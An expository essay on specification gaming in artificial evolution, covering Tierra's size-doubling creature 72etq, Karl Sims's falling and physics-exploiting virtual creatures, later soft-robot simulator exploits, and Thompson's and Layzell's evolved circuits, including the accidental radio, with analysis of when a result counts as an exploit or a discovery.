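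After another run, of 15 billion instructions, Ray examined a creature labeled 72etq and found that it used a technique called unrolling the loop. The ancestor's copy loop copies one instruction, updates a counter and two addresses, checks whether it has finished, and jumps back to the start. The checking and jumping are overhead. 72etq copies three instructions in each pass, so it checks and jumps only a third as often. Ray thought no human programmer would have written the code in such a jumbled style unless "very intoxicated", but programmers had already invented the technique itself.

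### What the slicer rewarded

Ray (1996), in *Tierra*, said that the only clearly defined fitness criterion he imposed was the one found in nature, the ability to replicate. Tim Taylor's *Creativity in Evolution* similarly classes Tierra as a system with no high-level goal. Both descriptions are accurate, but somebody had to decide how to allocate processor time, and that decision affected which creatures replicated best.

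Ray's rule gives a creature of length L an amount of time at each turn that is proportional to L raised to a power, p, which the experimenter chooses. Suppose that a creature executes c instructions for every instruction it copies. It then needs about cL steps to reproduce, so

turns needed to reproduce ∝ cL / Lᵖ = cL¹⁻ᵖ

If p is 0, every creature gets the same amount of time, and a creature half as long needs half as many turns to reproduce. If p is 1, which Ray called "size neutral", the length cancels out and only c matters. If p is above 1, longer creatures reproduce in fewer turns.

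Standish (2006), in *The influence of parsimony and randomness on complexity growth in Tierra*, later varied the setting more finely, scanning values between 0.9 and 1 in a soup of 131,072 instructions. He wanted to know which values produced more complex creatures. His estimate of complexity was, roughly, how much of a creature's code affects what it does.

| Value of p | Lengths it favours | What evolved |
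|---|---|---|
| Well below 1 | Short | Ray: creatures with 22 to 30 instructions, and many parasites |
| 0.95 to 0.96 | Short, but only slightly | Standish: the most complex creatures in his scan |
| 1 | None | Ray: lengths in the eighties, then a sudden jump to between about 400 and 800. Standish: ever longer creatures, until the soup died |
| Above 1 | Long | Ray: usually a plateau in the upper hundreds, but in one run more than 23,000 instructions |

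In Standish's runs, the creatures grew longer without becoming more complex, because they filled up with junk. The soup died when only one creature was left and it took up more than half the memory, leaving no room for a copy. Ray's own size-neutral runs didn't end this way, even after 2.86 billion instructions. Standish described his scan as a small pilot study, so the best setting for complexity is uncertain, but the setting's broad effect is clear in both researchers' results.

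Ray told Levy that at the outset selection favours efficiency "towards the size bias we set up". His complaint that researchers get back what they set up in simulations therefore applies to some of Tierra's best-known numbers. He got creatures of 22 instructions when the slicer favoured short ones and 23,000 when it favoured long ones. Nobody specified how the creatures should become shorter, and the solutions were remarkable, but Ray chose which sizes selection would favour.

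The reaper also created incentives. Its queue moved creatures up for errors and down for successes, and killed those at the top. This is quite close to ranking creatures by score, except that the ranking determined which ones died instead of which ones reproduced. Ray wanted to remove badly broken code, but he had still decided what counted as an error and which two instructions deserved credit.

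Parasitism is harder to attribute to the settings, though they certainly helped. Ray studied the ecology in detail only in soups that favoured small creatures, where dropping the copy procedure brings a large advantage. He also thought that selection for shortness had produced the social creatures. But no value of p specifies how a creature can manage without a copy procedure. A 45-instruction creature thrives when hosts are plentiful nearby and dies out without them, so its fitness depends on the rest of the population. Ray meant this when he said that the creatures invented their own fitness functions, and the evidence supports him on this point.

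### Is "exploit" the right word?

Ray constantly used the word "exploit" in the biological sense, as when a tick exploits a dog. GenProg's empty list was an exploit in a different sense, because it took advantage of a flaw in the laboratory's test. To decide whether anything in Tierra was an exploit of that kind, we need to know what Ray meant his rules to do.

Parasites rely on being able to run another creature's code. Ray allowed this deliberately. He wrote that the operating system would determine whether creatures could become parasites, predators or partners, and that they would evolve to exploit its features. The parasites therefore used the system as he intended, and he was delighted to have them. But he published this explanation after he had seen the parasites, so it may partly reflect hindsight. He told *Messenger* that he'd had "no idea" Tierra would produce all these different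 types. Even if he had accidentally let creatures run each other's code, parasites gave him the unplanned diversity he was looking for, so it would be odd to say they defeated his purpose.

Despite its name, 72etq has only 36 instructions. After measuring its length, it doubles the result by shifting it one binary place to the left, then reserves a block of 72. Ray had chosen the size-neutral setting for this run, but the slicer based each creature's processor time on the size of its block, which normally matches the length of its code. So 72etq received the processor time meant for a creature twice as long. Its copy loop subtracts two from the counter for each instruction copied, so it stops after 36.

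By the formula, a creature that reserves a block of size A needs cL/A turns when p is 1, so length cancels out only if A equals L. The adjusted counter raised the number of steps 72etq needed to copy each instruction from five to six, but with twice the processor time this was equivalent to three. The extra memory probably did it little harm. When the soup gets too full, the reaper kills whichever creature is at the top of the queue, so most of the harm from a wasteful reservation falls on others.

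72etq was an evolved exploit, even though Ray had set no task. Ray had written that the slicer's setting was meant to give no advantage to any size, and 72etq gained its advantage from the difference between the size that the slicer used and the length that Ray had in mind. Ray might have replied that this was no more an exploit than the parasites were. Ray (1993), in *An Evolutionary Approach to Synthetic Biology*, treats the operating system's rules as part of the "physics and chemistry" of the digital world, and expects evolution to find better ways of getting at the resources they manage. But the slicer's setting had a purpose, unlike the air that a bird uses to fly.

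72etq did little harm, since nobody was relying on it to do anything, but it made the experiment's records inaccurate. The number in a creature's name is supposed to be the length of its code, and this one is wrong by a factor of two. The run was also meant to be neutral to size, but it favored creatures that reserved more memory than they needed. Anyone using the run to study evolution without a size bias would have had to account for that.

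Ray reported the doubling matter-of-factly as a "separate adaptation" that he had to explain before readers could follow the unrolled loop. Levy misses it and presents the difference between 72 and 36 as a feat of compression. Kelly understood it and was charmed. In *Out of Control* he calls the creature "diabolically clever" and says it got its extra time by lying about its size. These writers were describing a curiosity in a closed simulation, and Kelly came closest to acknowledging that a rule had failed when he used the word "lying".

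The same trick would matter much more if processor time were a reward for work. Ray accepted that creatures evolving freely "do no 'useful' work", and he proposed inserting pieces of practical software into them and giving them processor time according to how well that software ran. Avida, a later system, rewards its creatures for tasks in much this way. An incentive of this kind is a fitness function, and a creature that could double its reward without improving its software would be the same kind of failure as the empty list.

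Ray did once want something specific from his creatures. For his ecological experiments, he needed populations that stayed genetically the same while he counted them. He set the mutation rate to zero, but the populations kept evolving because parasites copied unreliably and mixed pieces of code from different creatures. Kelly explains that the reaper sometimes killed a host while a parasite was using its copy procedure. If a new creature then took over the space, the parasite's offspring would end up with code from more than one source.

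Ray described this elsewhere as the spontaneous discovery of sex and a powerful force for evolutionary change, and joked to Kelly that it was "sex with the dead". It was a nuisance in the ecological experiments, and he added a rule that creatures must breed true.

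## How did Karl Sims's creatures cheat, and what did he make of it?

Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher, set his creatures tasks that anyone could judge by eye, whereas Ray gave his creatures no task and had to read their code to find out what his rules had rewarded. Sims's four-minute film *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (1994) shows creatures made of jointed blocks swimming, walking, jumping, following a light and fighting over a cube. He also described the work in two technical papers that year, one on the individual tasks and one on the contests. Evolution produced some creatures that scored well by falling over and others that drew energy from errors in the simulated physics.

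### How Sims grew bodies and brains

Animators who simulate physics get realistic movement but find it hard to make a simulated body do what they want. Other researchers had already evolved controllers for stick figures with hand-designed bodies. Sims let evolution design the body and the controller together.

Each creature's genes form a directed graph, a set of nodes connected by arrows. A node describes one block, including its dimensions and the type of joint that attaches it to the rest of the body. An arrow adds another block at a specified position, angle and scale. Sims's program builds the creature by starting at one node and following the arrows. If a node has an arrow to itself, the program adds the same block repeatedly, up to a limit, which can produce a tail. Two arrows to the same node produce a pair of matching limbs, so one mutation can change both.

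Each node also contains a smaller graph that describes a control circuit. Sensors in a block can detect the angle of its joint, contact with a surface or the direction of a light. Their signals pass through simple units that Sims called neurons. These can add or compare signals, store values or generate waves. The output becomes a force at the joint. A wave generator connected to a joint is enough to make a flipper beat. When the program copies a limb, it also copies the limb's circuit.

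Sims typically used a population of 300 creatures. He tested each one for about ten seconds of simulated time, kept the best fifth and filled the other 240 places with their offspring, with higher scorers producing more. Forty per cent of the offspring had one parent, and the rest combined the graphs of two. A run lasted 50 to 100 generations, and 100 generations took about three hours on a parallel computer with 32 processors. He did many separate runs because each tended to settle on one way of moving.

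| Task | What the score measured | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Swimming | Distance travelled by the centre of mass, per unit of time | Sims used the greatest distance from the start, so that circling earned little, and gave extra weight to speed near the end of the test |
| Walking | Speed over the ground | The score ignored vertical movement, and any way of getting about on land counted |
| Jumping | Greatest height of the creature's lowest part | Sims also suggested using the average height of the lowest part |
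| Following | Average speed towards a light | Each creature had several trials, with the light in different places |

### Falling over for speed

Lehman and colleagues report that when Sims first tried to evolve walking, he hoped for limbs or snake-like movements, but the creatures became tall and rigid, and fell over when the test began. Some turned somersaults as they landed, which carried them further.

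A simplified example shows why this paid. The numbers here are an illustration and do not come from Sims. Suppose that a creature is a uniform, rigid pole of height h, and that it topples without its foot slipping. Its centre of mass starts directly above the foot and ends up on the ground, h/2 to one side. In a ten-second test, it earns

score = (h/2) / 10 = h/20 metres per second

A 10-metre pole therefore scores 0.5 metres per second just by falling over, and a 20-metre pole scores twice as much. The test is long enough for the fall, since under Earth's gravity a 10-metre pole that starts with a one-degree lean hits the ground in a little over four seconds.

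Every extra bit of height raises the score, so selection can improve creatures in small steps. Walking requires several parts to move at the right times, and few randomly generated creatures can do that. Sims's rules for muscles also made walking harder for large creatures. He made a joint's maximum strength proportional to the cross-section of the blocks, while mass depends on volume. If a creature doubles in every dimension, its muscles become four times as strong but it weighs eight times as much. A tall creature can still fall over, since falling doesn't require muscles.

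The exploit also depends on the test being short, because a pole can fall only once. Over 100 seconds, the same 10-metre pole would average just 0.05 metres per second.

Sims kept the walking score but changed the starting conditions. Before the test, he ran the simulation with no friction or muscle forces until the creature's centre of mass had sunk as low as it would go. The creature couldn't hold itself up and its feet could slide out from under it, so it started the test with no height left to convert into speed.

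### Falling onto the cube

In the contests, Sims placed two creatures on opposite sides of a cube and gave them eight seconds to gain control of it. If d₁ and d₂ are their final distances from the cube, the first creature's score is

f₁ = 1 + (d₂ − d₁) / (d₁ + d₂)

The second creature's score is calculated the same way, with the distances swapped, so the two scores always add up to 2. If the first creature finishes 1 metre away and the second 3 metres away, they score 1.5 and 0.5. A creature can therefore gain by getting close to the cube or by keeping its opponent away. Sims also gave extra credit to a creature that reached around the cube.

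A tall creature could topple onto the cube before its opponent had crawled there. Sims called this strategy "inelegant" and made taller creatures start further back. Each creature had to fit under an imaginary sloping ceiling that met the ground on the side nearest the cube and rose away from it. If the slope were 45 degrees, a pole would have to stand its own height back from the ceiling's lower edge, and its tip would land exactly on that edge when it fell. Sims also let the creatures' bodies settle first, as he had done for walking.

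These measures didn't eliminate falling. The successful results Sims lists include creatures that reached out while falling forward and landed on the cube, along with others that crawled or rolled to it. He seems to have objected to creatures winning by height alone. The overall winner in a final set of contests had two arms, and it quickly knocked the cube aside with one and caught it with the other. A less successful crab-like creature walked well but went straight past the cube and over its opponent.

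### Energy from nowhere

Falling over breaks no law of physics. Two other exploits did, because they relied on faults in Sims's simulator.

A simulator calculates motion in small time steps. According to Lehman and colleagues, Sims first used the simplest method, the Euler method, which assumes that speeds and forces stay the same throughout each step. This works well for slow movement, but the errors grow when something changes direction quickly. Some swimmers evolved to twitch small body parts rapidly, and the errors gave them extra energy that drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

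The textbook case of a weight bouncing on a spring shows how fast the errors can grow. With no friction, its energy should stay constant. The Euler method multiplies it at every step by

1 + (2πf × Δt)²

where f is the number of bounces per second and Δt is the length of the step in seconds. With steps of a hundredth of a second, a weight that bounces once a second gains about 0.4% per step, or roughly half as much energy again after one second. At five bounces a second it gains about 10% per step, and after one second it has more than 10,000 times the energy it started with. These are not Sims's figures, and water resistance would have slowed his creatures down, but they show why selection would favour a twitch over a steady stroke.

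The other fault involved collisions. Blocks in a simulator can overlap slightly when they collide, and the program has to push them apart. When Sims was evolving jumpers, some creatures knocked the corners of two of their own body parts together, which triggered an error that threw the creatures into the air. In reality, the forces between two parts of the same body cancel out, so a creature can't lift itself this way.

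Lehman and colleagues say that Sims patched these faults, after which the creatures evolved ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

### What Sims said at the time

In both of his 1994 papers, Sims discusses falling over as something an experimenter may need to prevent, and in the paper on the contests he also lists it among the ways creatures reached the cube. But he doesn't say in either paper that his walkers evolved tall, rigid bodies or turned somersaults. Those details come from Lehman and colleagues, who link to a video.

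The twitching swimmers and self-propelled jumpers appear in neither paper. Sims describes a more accurate way of calculating motion, the Runge-Kutta-Fehlberg method, which estimates its own error and shortens the step when necessary. This fits the story that he had to replace the Euler method, but he doesn't mention having used the Euler method. For collisions, he describes only the finished procedure.

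The detailed accounts of these two exploits therefore come from the collection by Lehman and colleagues, which first circulated in 2018, 24 years after the experiments. Sims was one of its many co-authors, so the accounts are probably reliable, but they may have become tidier over time. A similar story to the collision one appeared much earlier. In *The Power of Simulation* (1999), the literary scholar Katherine Hayles described creatures that grew paddles and moved by hitting themselves with them, which she attributed to a bug in how the simulator conserved momentum. She had seen Sims's film and discussed it at length with a colleague, Nicholas Gessler, but she doesn't give a source for the paddles. Her account may describe the jumping bug or a separate exploit.

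Both papers contain a general warning. Sims wrote that any bugs that leak energy, and even rounding errors, "will inevitably be discovered and exploited by the evolving creatures". He added that this could be a "lazy and often amusing" way to debug a simulator, though "not necessarily the most practical". He had apparently seen it happen several times, and he concluded that a simulation should be made reasonably accurate before relying on it.

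Sims remained amused by the cheating. On his web page for the film, he points visitors to "Virtual Creature Bloopers", a set of outtakes in which creatures found "unexpected methods of cheating".

In the papers, Sims is much more enthusiastic about another type of surprise. He found it hard to work out how his evolved control circuits functioned, and suspected that some of their parts did nothing. For him, a main benefit of artificial evolution was that nobody had to understand the circuits. He thought a controller capable of intelligent behaviour might be a "complex mess beyond our understanding", and suggested that evolving one could be easier than designing one.

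Sims didn't discuss how this hope related to his warning about bugs. If nobody can follow how a creature works, it becomes harder to tell whether it has solved the problem or found a flaw. This mattered less in his experiments because he could watch the creatures, and could see that a falling pole wasn't walking without understanding its control circuit. But a swimmer that got a small part of its speed from a calculation error might look normal, and selection would still favour it. To find the error, Sims would have had to check the creature's energy as well as watch it swim.

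### Whose intentions?

Hayles argued that a designer's intentions are implicit in the fitness function and become explicit when he steps in, as Sims did with his repairs, to encourage "interesting" results and rule out "inelegant" ones. On her reading, the simulation's meaning comes from the designer, the creatures, the computer and the audience together.

The falling creatures moved across the ground at high speed, which was what the walking score measured, and Sims had defined walking loosely enough to include any movement on land. He kept creatures that shuffled and hobbled, and even some that wagged a limb in the air to rock themselves forward. The score did not distinguish these from a creature that toppled over. Sims excluded toppling because he wanted creatures that propelled themselves, and readers learn this mainly from his decision to let the bodies settle before scoring them.

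Her argument is weaker when applied to the faults in the simulator. She treats the paddles and the falling creatures as examples of the same thing, but a physicist could have found the momentum bug by checking whether the simulator conserved momentum, without knowing who Sims was or what the creatures were for. Sims's intentions still mattered somewhat, because he chose to imitate real physics, and a game designer might have preferred impossible jumps. But once he had made that choice, whether the simulator was wrong was a matter of fact.

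Hayles also slightly misdescribes one of Sims's fixes when she says that he limited how tall the creatures could get. His papers describe a limit on the number of blocks but none on height, and the sloping ceiling only made tall creatures start further away.

Her broader point does explain why the fitness function needed repairs. Sims could write down a preference only once he was aware of it, and seeing a creature violate it was a good way to become aware of it. The repairs are therefore an incomplete guide to what he wanted, because they reflect only the preferences that some creature happened to violate.

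Jeffrey Ventrella, who was also evolving animated walkers in the 1990s, had a similar preference. *Emergent Morphology* reports that his populations all got better at moving, but often by swinging the head wildly to shift their weight or by using it as a foot. Neither behaviour broke the simulator's physics or lowered the reward for locomotion, but this wasn't how Ventrella expected a head to behave, so he penalised rapid head movements and collisions. He found it difficult to balance these penalties against the reward for speed.

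### The same problems in other simulators

Few researchers followed Sims at first, partly because the work needed so much computing power. By 1999 ordinary PCs were fast enough, and companies were selling physics engines, which are ready-made programs for simulating moving objects. In *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*, Taylor and Massey (2001) described how they rebuilt Sims's system with a physics engine made by MathEngine, where they worked at the time.

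Taylor and Massey found it surprisingly difficult to write a score for moving forwards. When they measured how far a swimmer's centre of mass had travelled, many runs produced creatures that gave one strong push and then drifted to a halt. One push was enough to win in a population of random creatures, but the winners' descendants often had no easy route to continuous swimming, so the whole population got stuck. Sims had given extra weight to speed near the end of the test to discourage this. Taylor and Massey did the same, and it helped, but populations still got stuck fairly often.

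Other creatures started the test folded up and then unfolded in one direction, which moved their centre of mass without any swimming. Taylor and Massey tried scoring each creature by the body part that moved least, so that stretching out one end would not be enough. They also tested some creatures for longer, but however long the test, they could never be sure that a creature would keep moving afterwards.

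Sims thought that a careful enough score could presumably rule out every unwanted behaviour. But he had hoped to describe what he wanted in general terms and leave the details to evolution, and each new condition took him further from that goal. Even simple scores sometimes produced what he wanted, though, and he evolved snakes, breaststrokers and corkscrew swimmers. He partly shaped this variety himself, because he often looked at a run after a few generations and continued only if the creatures seemed interesting.

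Some creatures also evolved movements so forceful that the physics engine could no longer calculate them, and their body parts flew off in random directions. Taylor and Massey counted the engine's warnings and stopped any test that had too many. They had tried other engines too, and concluded that all of them became unstable in some situations and that evolution would almost inevitably find those situations. Their conclusion is very close to Sims's warning, even though they worked for a company that sold such an engine.

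Ray, the creator of Tierra, used the same engine in *Aesthetically Evolved Virtual Pets*, where he applied what he called aesthetic, emotional and empathetic selection to a system derived from Sims's. A person watched the creatures and picked the parents of the next generation, so there was no fitness function. Taylor and Massey report that Ray deliberately chose some creatures whose parts flew apart and then came back together, and rejected those that never recovered. The glitch had made Taylor and Massey stop a test, but Ray liked it because he wanted creatures that were beautiful or strange and did not mind if they broke the laws of physics.

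### Two ways to fail at jumping

Peter Krcah, a computer scientist at Charles University in Prague, wanted to improve this type of evolution. His thesis, *Evolutionary development of robotic organisms* (2013), introduced an algorithm that outperformed the earlier approach on every task he tested. Such comparisons depend on the scores, so a score that rewards the wrong thing can make a failure look like progress.

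Lehman and colleagues describe how this nearly happened when Krcah tried to evolve jumping. He first scored creatures by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. This usually produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres off the ground, but occasionally it produced a tall tower that stood still. If a creature's centre of gravity is halfway up its body, a 15-centimetre creature that jumps 7 centimetres scores 14.5 centimetres, while a 30-centimetre tower scores 15 centimetres without moving.

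Krcah then tried to measure the jump itself. He scored each creature by how high the block that started closest to the ground got, so a motionless tower would earn nothing. Some of the new creatures were extremely tall, and their scores were nearly ten times higher than before.

When Krcah watched them, he saw that they were somersaulting instead of jumping. Each had a long, thin pole for a body with a few large blocks on top, like a head. It kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air. The foot was the block that had started closest to the ground, so the somersault got a very high score.

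Sims's jumping score differs from Krcah's second attempt in one detail. Sims measured the height of a creature's lowest part, presumably whichever part was lowest at that moment. On that reading, the tower would have scored nothing, and the somersaulting pole would have scored very little, because its head was near the ground by the time its foot was in the air. But Sims's score did not protect against bugs in the simulator, and his own jumpers had reached great heights by hitting themselves.

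### Robots that vibrated

By the 2010s researchers were evolving creatures with soft bodies. Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues (2013), in *Unshackling Evolution*, built theirs from small cubes of four simulated materials, usually in a space of 10 by 10 by 10 cubes. Two materials acted as muscle, rhythmically swelling and shrinking by 20%. The third was soft and passive, and the fourth was stiff like bone. The team evolved populations of 30 for 1,000 generations, scoring each creature by how far its centre of mass moved in ten muscle cycles.

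To save computing time, their simulator adjusted the length of its steps to suit each robot. It assumed that a robot with many cubes would be less stable, and used shorter steps. A robot with few cubes got longer ones. Lehman and colleagues explain how this shortcut led to an exploit:

1. Robots evolved that had only a few cubes, so the simulator used long steps.
2. During a long step, the lowest cubes could sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision.
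3. The simulator then corrected the overlap by pushing the robot upwards.
4. The push added energy that the robot's muscles had not supplied, and the robot vibrated and drifted quickly across the ground.

Cheney's team increased the damping when a robot touched the ground, raised the minimum size and adjusted how the simulator chose its steps. The last change dealt with the shortcut itself, while raising the minimum size only kept robots away from the conditions in which the shortcut failed worst.

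A robot can vibrate without exploiting the simulator. One of the common types that Cheney and colleagues found, which they named the Jitter, moves forward by bouncing its back end up and down. It has a long body, often made mostly of muscle, and a viewer could easily confuse it with one of the tiny vibrating robots. The Jitter gets its energy from its muscles, while the tiny robots get theirs from the simulator's corrections, and a video doesn't show the difference. Sims could identify a falling creature by watching it, but Cheney's team had to find out how their simulator set its time steps.

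Researchers who evolve robots still plan for this problem. *The value of information and the emergence of communication in evolved e-puck robots* (2026) lists the exploitation of simulator flaws as the main risk of evolving controllers in simulation. The researchers rebuilt a model of the e-puck, a small teaching robot, in a physics engine and checked each component before evolution began. They scored the robots only on the time they spent over food, with no reward for sending signals or approaching a partner, because they were studying whether communication would evolve.

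## Is an evolved circuit that picks up radio signals a discovery or an exploit?

Researchers can avoid simulator flaws by testing every candidate on real hardware. Adrian Thompson, and later Paul Layzell, did this with electronic circuits at the University of Sussex. Real components can't break the laws of physics, but they have many properties that circuit designers normally ignore. Thompson evolved a circuit that told two tones apart and relied partly on components with no wired path to its output. Layzell tried to evolve circuits that would generate a steady signal, but some apparently amplified radio waves from nearby computers instead.

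### Thompson's tone detector

A field-programmable gate array, or FPGA, is a chip that a computer can rewire by loading new settings into its memory. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) described the first circuit evolved directly on one. Thompson used a 10-by-10 corner of a chip with 64 rows of 64 cells. Each cell exchanges signals with its four neighbours and performs a simple logical operation on what it receives. The settings for the 100 cells took up 1,800 bits, which served as the circuit's genes. No combination of settings could damage the chip, so Thompson allowed evolution to produce any of them.

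The input was a square wave, which switches between two voltages, at a frequency of either 1 or 10 kilohertz (thousands of cycles per second). Thompson wanted the output to go to 5 volts for one frequency and 0 volts for the other. This would have been easy with a clock or a few external components to time the wave, but he supplied neither. Each cell responds within a few billionths of a second, and the circuit had to distinguish between periods roughly 100,000 times longer, which many people thought couldn't be done.

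To score a circuit, Thompson's equipment loaded it onto the chip and played ten half-second tones, five at each frequency, in random order. For each tone, a device called an integrator added up the output voltage to give a reading. The score was

fitness = 1/10 × | k₁ Σ i₁ − k₂ Σ i₁₀ |

where i₁ stands for the readings from the 1-kilohertz tones and i₁₀ for those from the 10-kilohertz tones. A circuit scores well if its average output is high for one tone and low for the other. The vertical bars mean that it doesn't matter which is which.

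Thompson chose the constants k₁ and k₂, which differ by less than 1%, so that a circuit that merely copied its input to its output would score zero. When he weighted the two tones equally, the integrator's readings for them differed slightly, so copying earned a small score and evolution could not get past copying. He had also tried checking only whether the output was above or below the voltage that separates a logical 0 from a 1. This failed too, and he stressed that a score has to reward very small improvements.

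The best of Thompson's 50 initial random circuits produced a constant 5 volts, whatever the input. By generation 1,400, the best circuit's output was mostly high for one tone and mostly low for the other, with waveforms that he found very strange. The last visible faults disappeared at around generation 4,100. The experiment took two to three weeks, during which he worked on something else.

To find out how the final circuit worked, Thompson first traced every path that led to the output, and so ruled out about half of the cells and wires. He then wrote a program that picked a cell at random, held its output at a fixed value and measured the score. If the score fell, the program released the cell. Otherwise it left the cell fixed and picked another. Some cells had so little influence that the program missed it, so he also watched his oscilloscope, which displays a signal as a moving line,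 for minutes at a time.

Thompson was left with 32 cells that he couldn't fix at a constant value without harming performance. Some of them had no path to the output, yet fixing one of these degraded the circuit severely. He thought they might affect their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling. The chip's designers meant each cell to act as a logic gate, with an output of 0 or 1, but physically it is a group of transistors whose voltages can take values in between. Human designers avoid arrangements in which these values matter because they can't calculate what will happen, whereas Thompson only had to measure it.

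Those physical properties vary with temperature. During the run, the chip's case stayed within about 5 degrees of 31°C. Thompson later heated the chip to 43°C with a light bulb and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows on a cool evening. At each extreme, the output for one of the tones flicked to the wrong voltage a small fraction of the time. He also loaded the final population into a different part of the chip. The best circuit lost about 7% of its score there, but another member of the population was almost perfect, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance.

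Lehman and colleagues make the circuit sound more fragile than this. They say it worked only in the laboratory's temperature conditions and exploited manufacturing peculiarities of that particular chip. Thompson's paper reports no test on a second chip, although he expected the circuit to fail on one because nominally identical chips differ slightly in their delays. He proposed testing each future circuit on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that only circuits that worked on all of them would score well.

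### The evolved radio

Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regularly repeating signal, without using capacitors, because large ones are difficult to build into a chip. Engineers usually set an oscillator's frequency with a capacitor, which stores charge, and a resistor, which controls how fast the charge drains away. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes how he plugged ten transistors into a board of programmable switches, and how each circuit's genes specified which switches were on.

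A random network of transistors is extremely unlikely to oscillate. When Layzell rewarded only oscillation in preliminary experiments, evolution had nothing to build on. He therefore gave credit for the strength of any output signal, even if it was just noise. The new fitness function was

fitness = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

Here a is the signal's amplitude, or strength, f is its average frequency, and k is a constant. f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest of 20 frequency readings taken over two milliseconds. The fraction rewards a steady frequency, and the last bracket rewards one close to the target of 25 kilohertz. If f was 60 hertz or less, the circuit scored only a. Layzell chose this limit to exclude mains hum, the 50-hertz signal from British electrical wiring. He had foreseen that a circuit might pick up a stray signal, but he guarded against only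 this source.

Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators that came within 1% of the target frequency, with an amplitude of at least 100 millivolts. Some other circuits scored highly, but the oscilloscope showed weak signals of 10 to 50 millivolts with rapidly fluctuating frequencies. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from computers in the laboratory, and that those signals were steady enough over two milliseconds to score well.

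An unsteady signal can receive much of the reward. Suppose, for example, that the average frequency is 20 kilohertz and the lowest reading is 80% of the highest. The frequency part of the score is then 0.8 × 20,000k = 16,000k, compared with 25,000k for a perfect oscillator.

A radio needs an aerial and an input that draws almost no current. Bird and Layzell identified the copper tracks on the circuit board as the aerial and an open switch as the input. As evidence, they reported that in many of the non-oscillating circuits, the output voltage rose when a person's hand came close and stayed high until the person moved away or touched something earthed. This confirms that the inputs were very sensitive, but it doesn't show where the signals came from. Switching off the computers would have been a more direct test, but Bird and Layzell don't mention doing this, and they write only that the circuits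 "seem" to have amplified radio signals.

The real oscillators also depended on incidental conditions. Some stopped when a soldering iron on a nearby workbench was unplugged. After Layzell reloaded such a circuit, it worked whether the iron was on or off, but only if the computer set the switches in the original order. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%. In earlier experiments, he had evolved circuits that stopped working when he unplugged the oscilloscope, because it had given current a path to ground.

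### Pask's ear

Bird and Layzell described the radio as only the second device ever to construct a sensor the way nature does, by turning existing parts to a new use, and did not present it as a failed oscillator. Their example from nature was the mammalian middle ear, which contains a bone that once supported the gills of fish and later propped up their jaws. Similarly, nobody had designed Layzell's switches and copper tracks to receive radio waves.

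The earlier device was an electrochemical "ear" that Gordon Pask, a British cybernetician, demonstrated in 1958. Pask put platinum electrodes in a dish of ferrous sulphate solution and supplied a limited electric current. Threads of iron grew where the most current flowed and dissolved where it stopped. When the system did what he wanted, he rewarded it with more current, which allowed more threads to grow. Vibration, temperature and magnetic fields also affect the threads, so he could train the system to respond to things he had built no sensor for. After about half a day, it could distinguish a 50-hertz tone from a 100-hertz one. He also grew systems that could detect magnetism and differences in acidity.

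Bird and Layzell argued that a simulation can't produce a new sensor in this way, because the programmer has to decide in advance how the environment can affect each component. No mutation could have given Sims's creatures hearing, for example, because his world contained no sound.

In 2003 Bird, Layzell and colleagues, in *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots*, made a similar argument to readers of Leonardo, a journal about art and science. They used Peter Cariani's taxonomy of adaptive systems, which has three levels:

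- Non-adaptive devices, such as most production-line robots, always respond to a situation in the same way.
- Adaptive computational devices can learn new links between what they sense and what they do, but their sensors and ways of acting are fixed.
- Structurally adaptive devices can also construct new sensors or ways of acting.

Bird and colleagues wrote that learning is like making new words from a fixed alphabet, while constructing a sensor is like adding a letter to it. Cariani calls a device "epistemically autonomous" if it constructs its own sensors or ways of acting, and so determines what it can know about the world. Bird and colleagues proposed using such devices in interactive art, where the artist would guide the work somewhat as a trainer guides an animal, and would no longer be its only author.

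The journal's editors changed the passage about the aerial to read "We achieved this", which implied that the researchers had built the radio. They later printed a correction to "The circuits achieved this".

Pask rewarded his system for telling tones apart, so he got what he asked for when it became an ear, whereas Layzell wanted an oscillator and got a radio receiver. The comparison with Pask misses this important difference. Cariani's taxonomy doesn't capture it either, because it classifies devices by what they can change about themselves, regardless of whether anyone wants the result.

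An engineer who needed an oscillator would have rejected the radio. It produced no signal of its own, so it would presumably have had nothing to amplify in a room without computers. Engineers call such stray signals interference and normally try to keep them out. Layzell seems to have agreed that the radios failed as oscillators, since their signals were too weak to meet the 100-millivolt standard for his ten successes.

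The engineer might have rejected those ten too, because nobody can mass-produce an oscillator whose frequency depends so heavily on the individual transistors. Bird and Layzell admitted that their circuits didn't always generalise well. They argued that tighter constraints would make such circuits easier to understand, but would also remove the advantages of unconventional design, including new sensors.

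### Three questions

The radio was a discovery for researchers interested in sensors, and an exploit for anyone who needed an oscillator. Together with Thompson's circuit, it suggests three questions for sorting such cases:

1. Does the result meet the stated requirement?
2. Does it still work outside the test conditions?
3. Would the person who asked for it accept it once someone explained how it works?

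A result is a discovery if it scores well, the requester would accept it, and it works outside the test conditions. If it scores well but the requester would reject it, it is an exploit. If the requester would accept it but it works only under the test conditions, it is a fragile solution that may improve with more varied tests, as Thompson hoped.

Lehman and colleagues describe four other results that make useful comparisons. One is the lens system that met its formal specification with a lens more than 20 metres thick. Another comes from *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), in which Cully, Clune and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot to recover quickly from damage. They used a simulator to evolve a large map of gaits, classified by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. With five possible values per foot, from 0 to 100%, the map had 5⁶ = 15,625 places. The algorithm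 searched for the fastest gait for each place and filled about 13,000 of them. The team assumed that the place for walking without any foot touching the ground would have to stay empty, but the simulated robot filled it by flipping onto its back and walking on its elbows.

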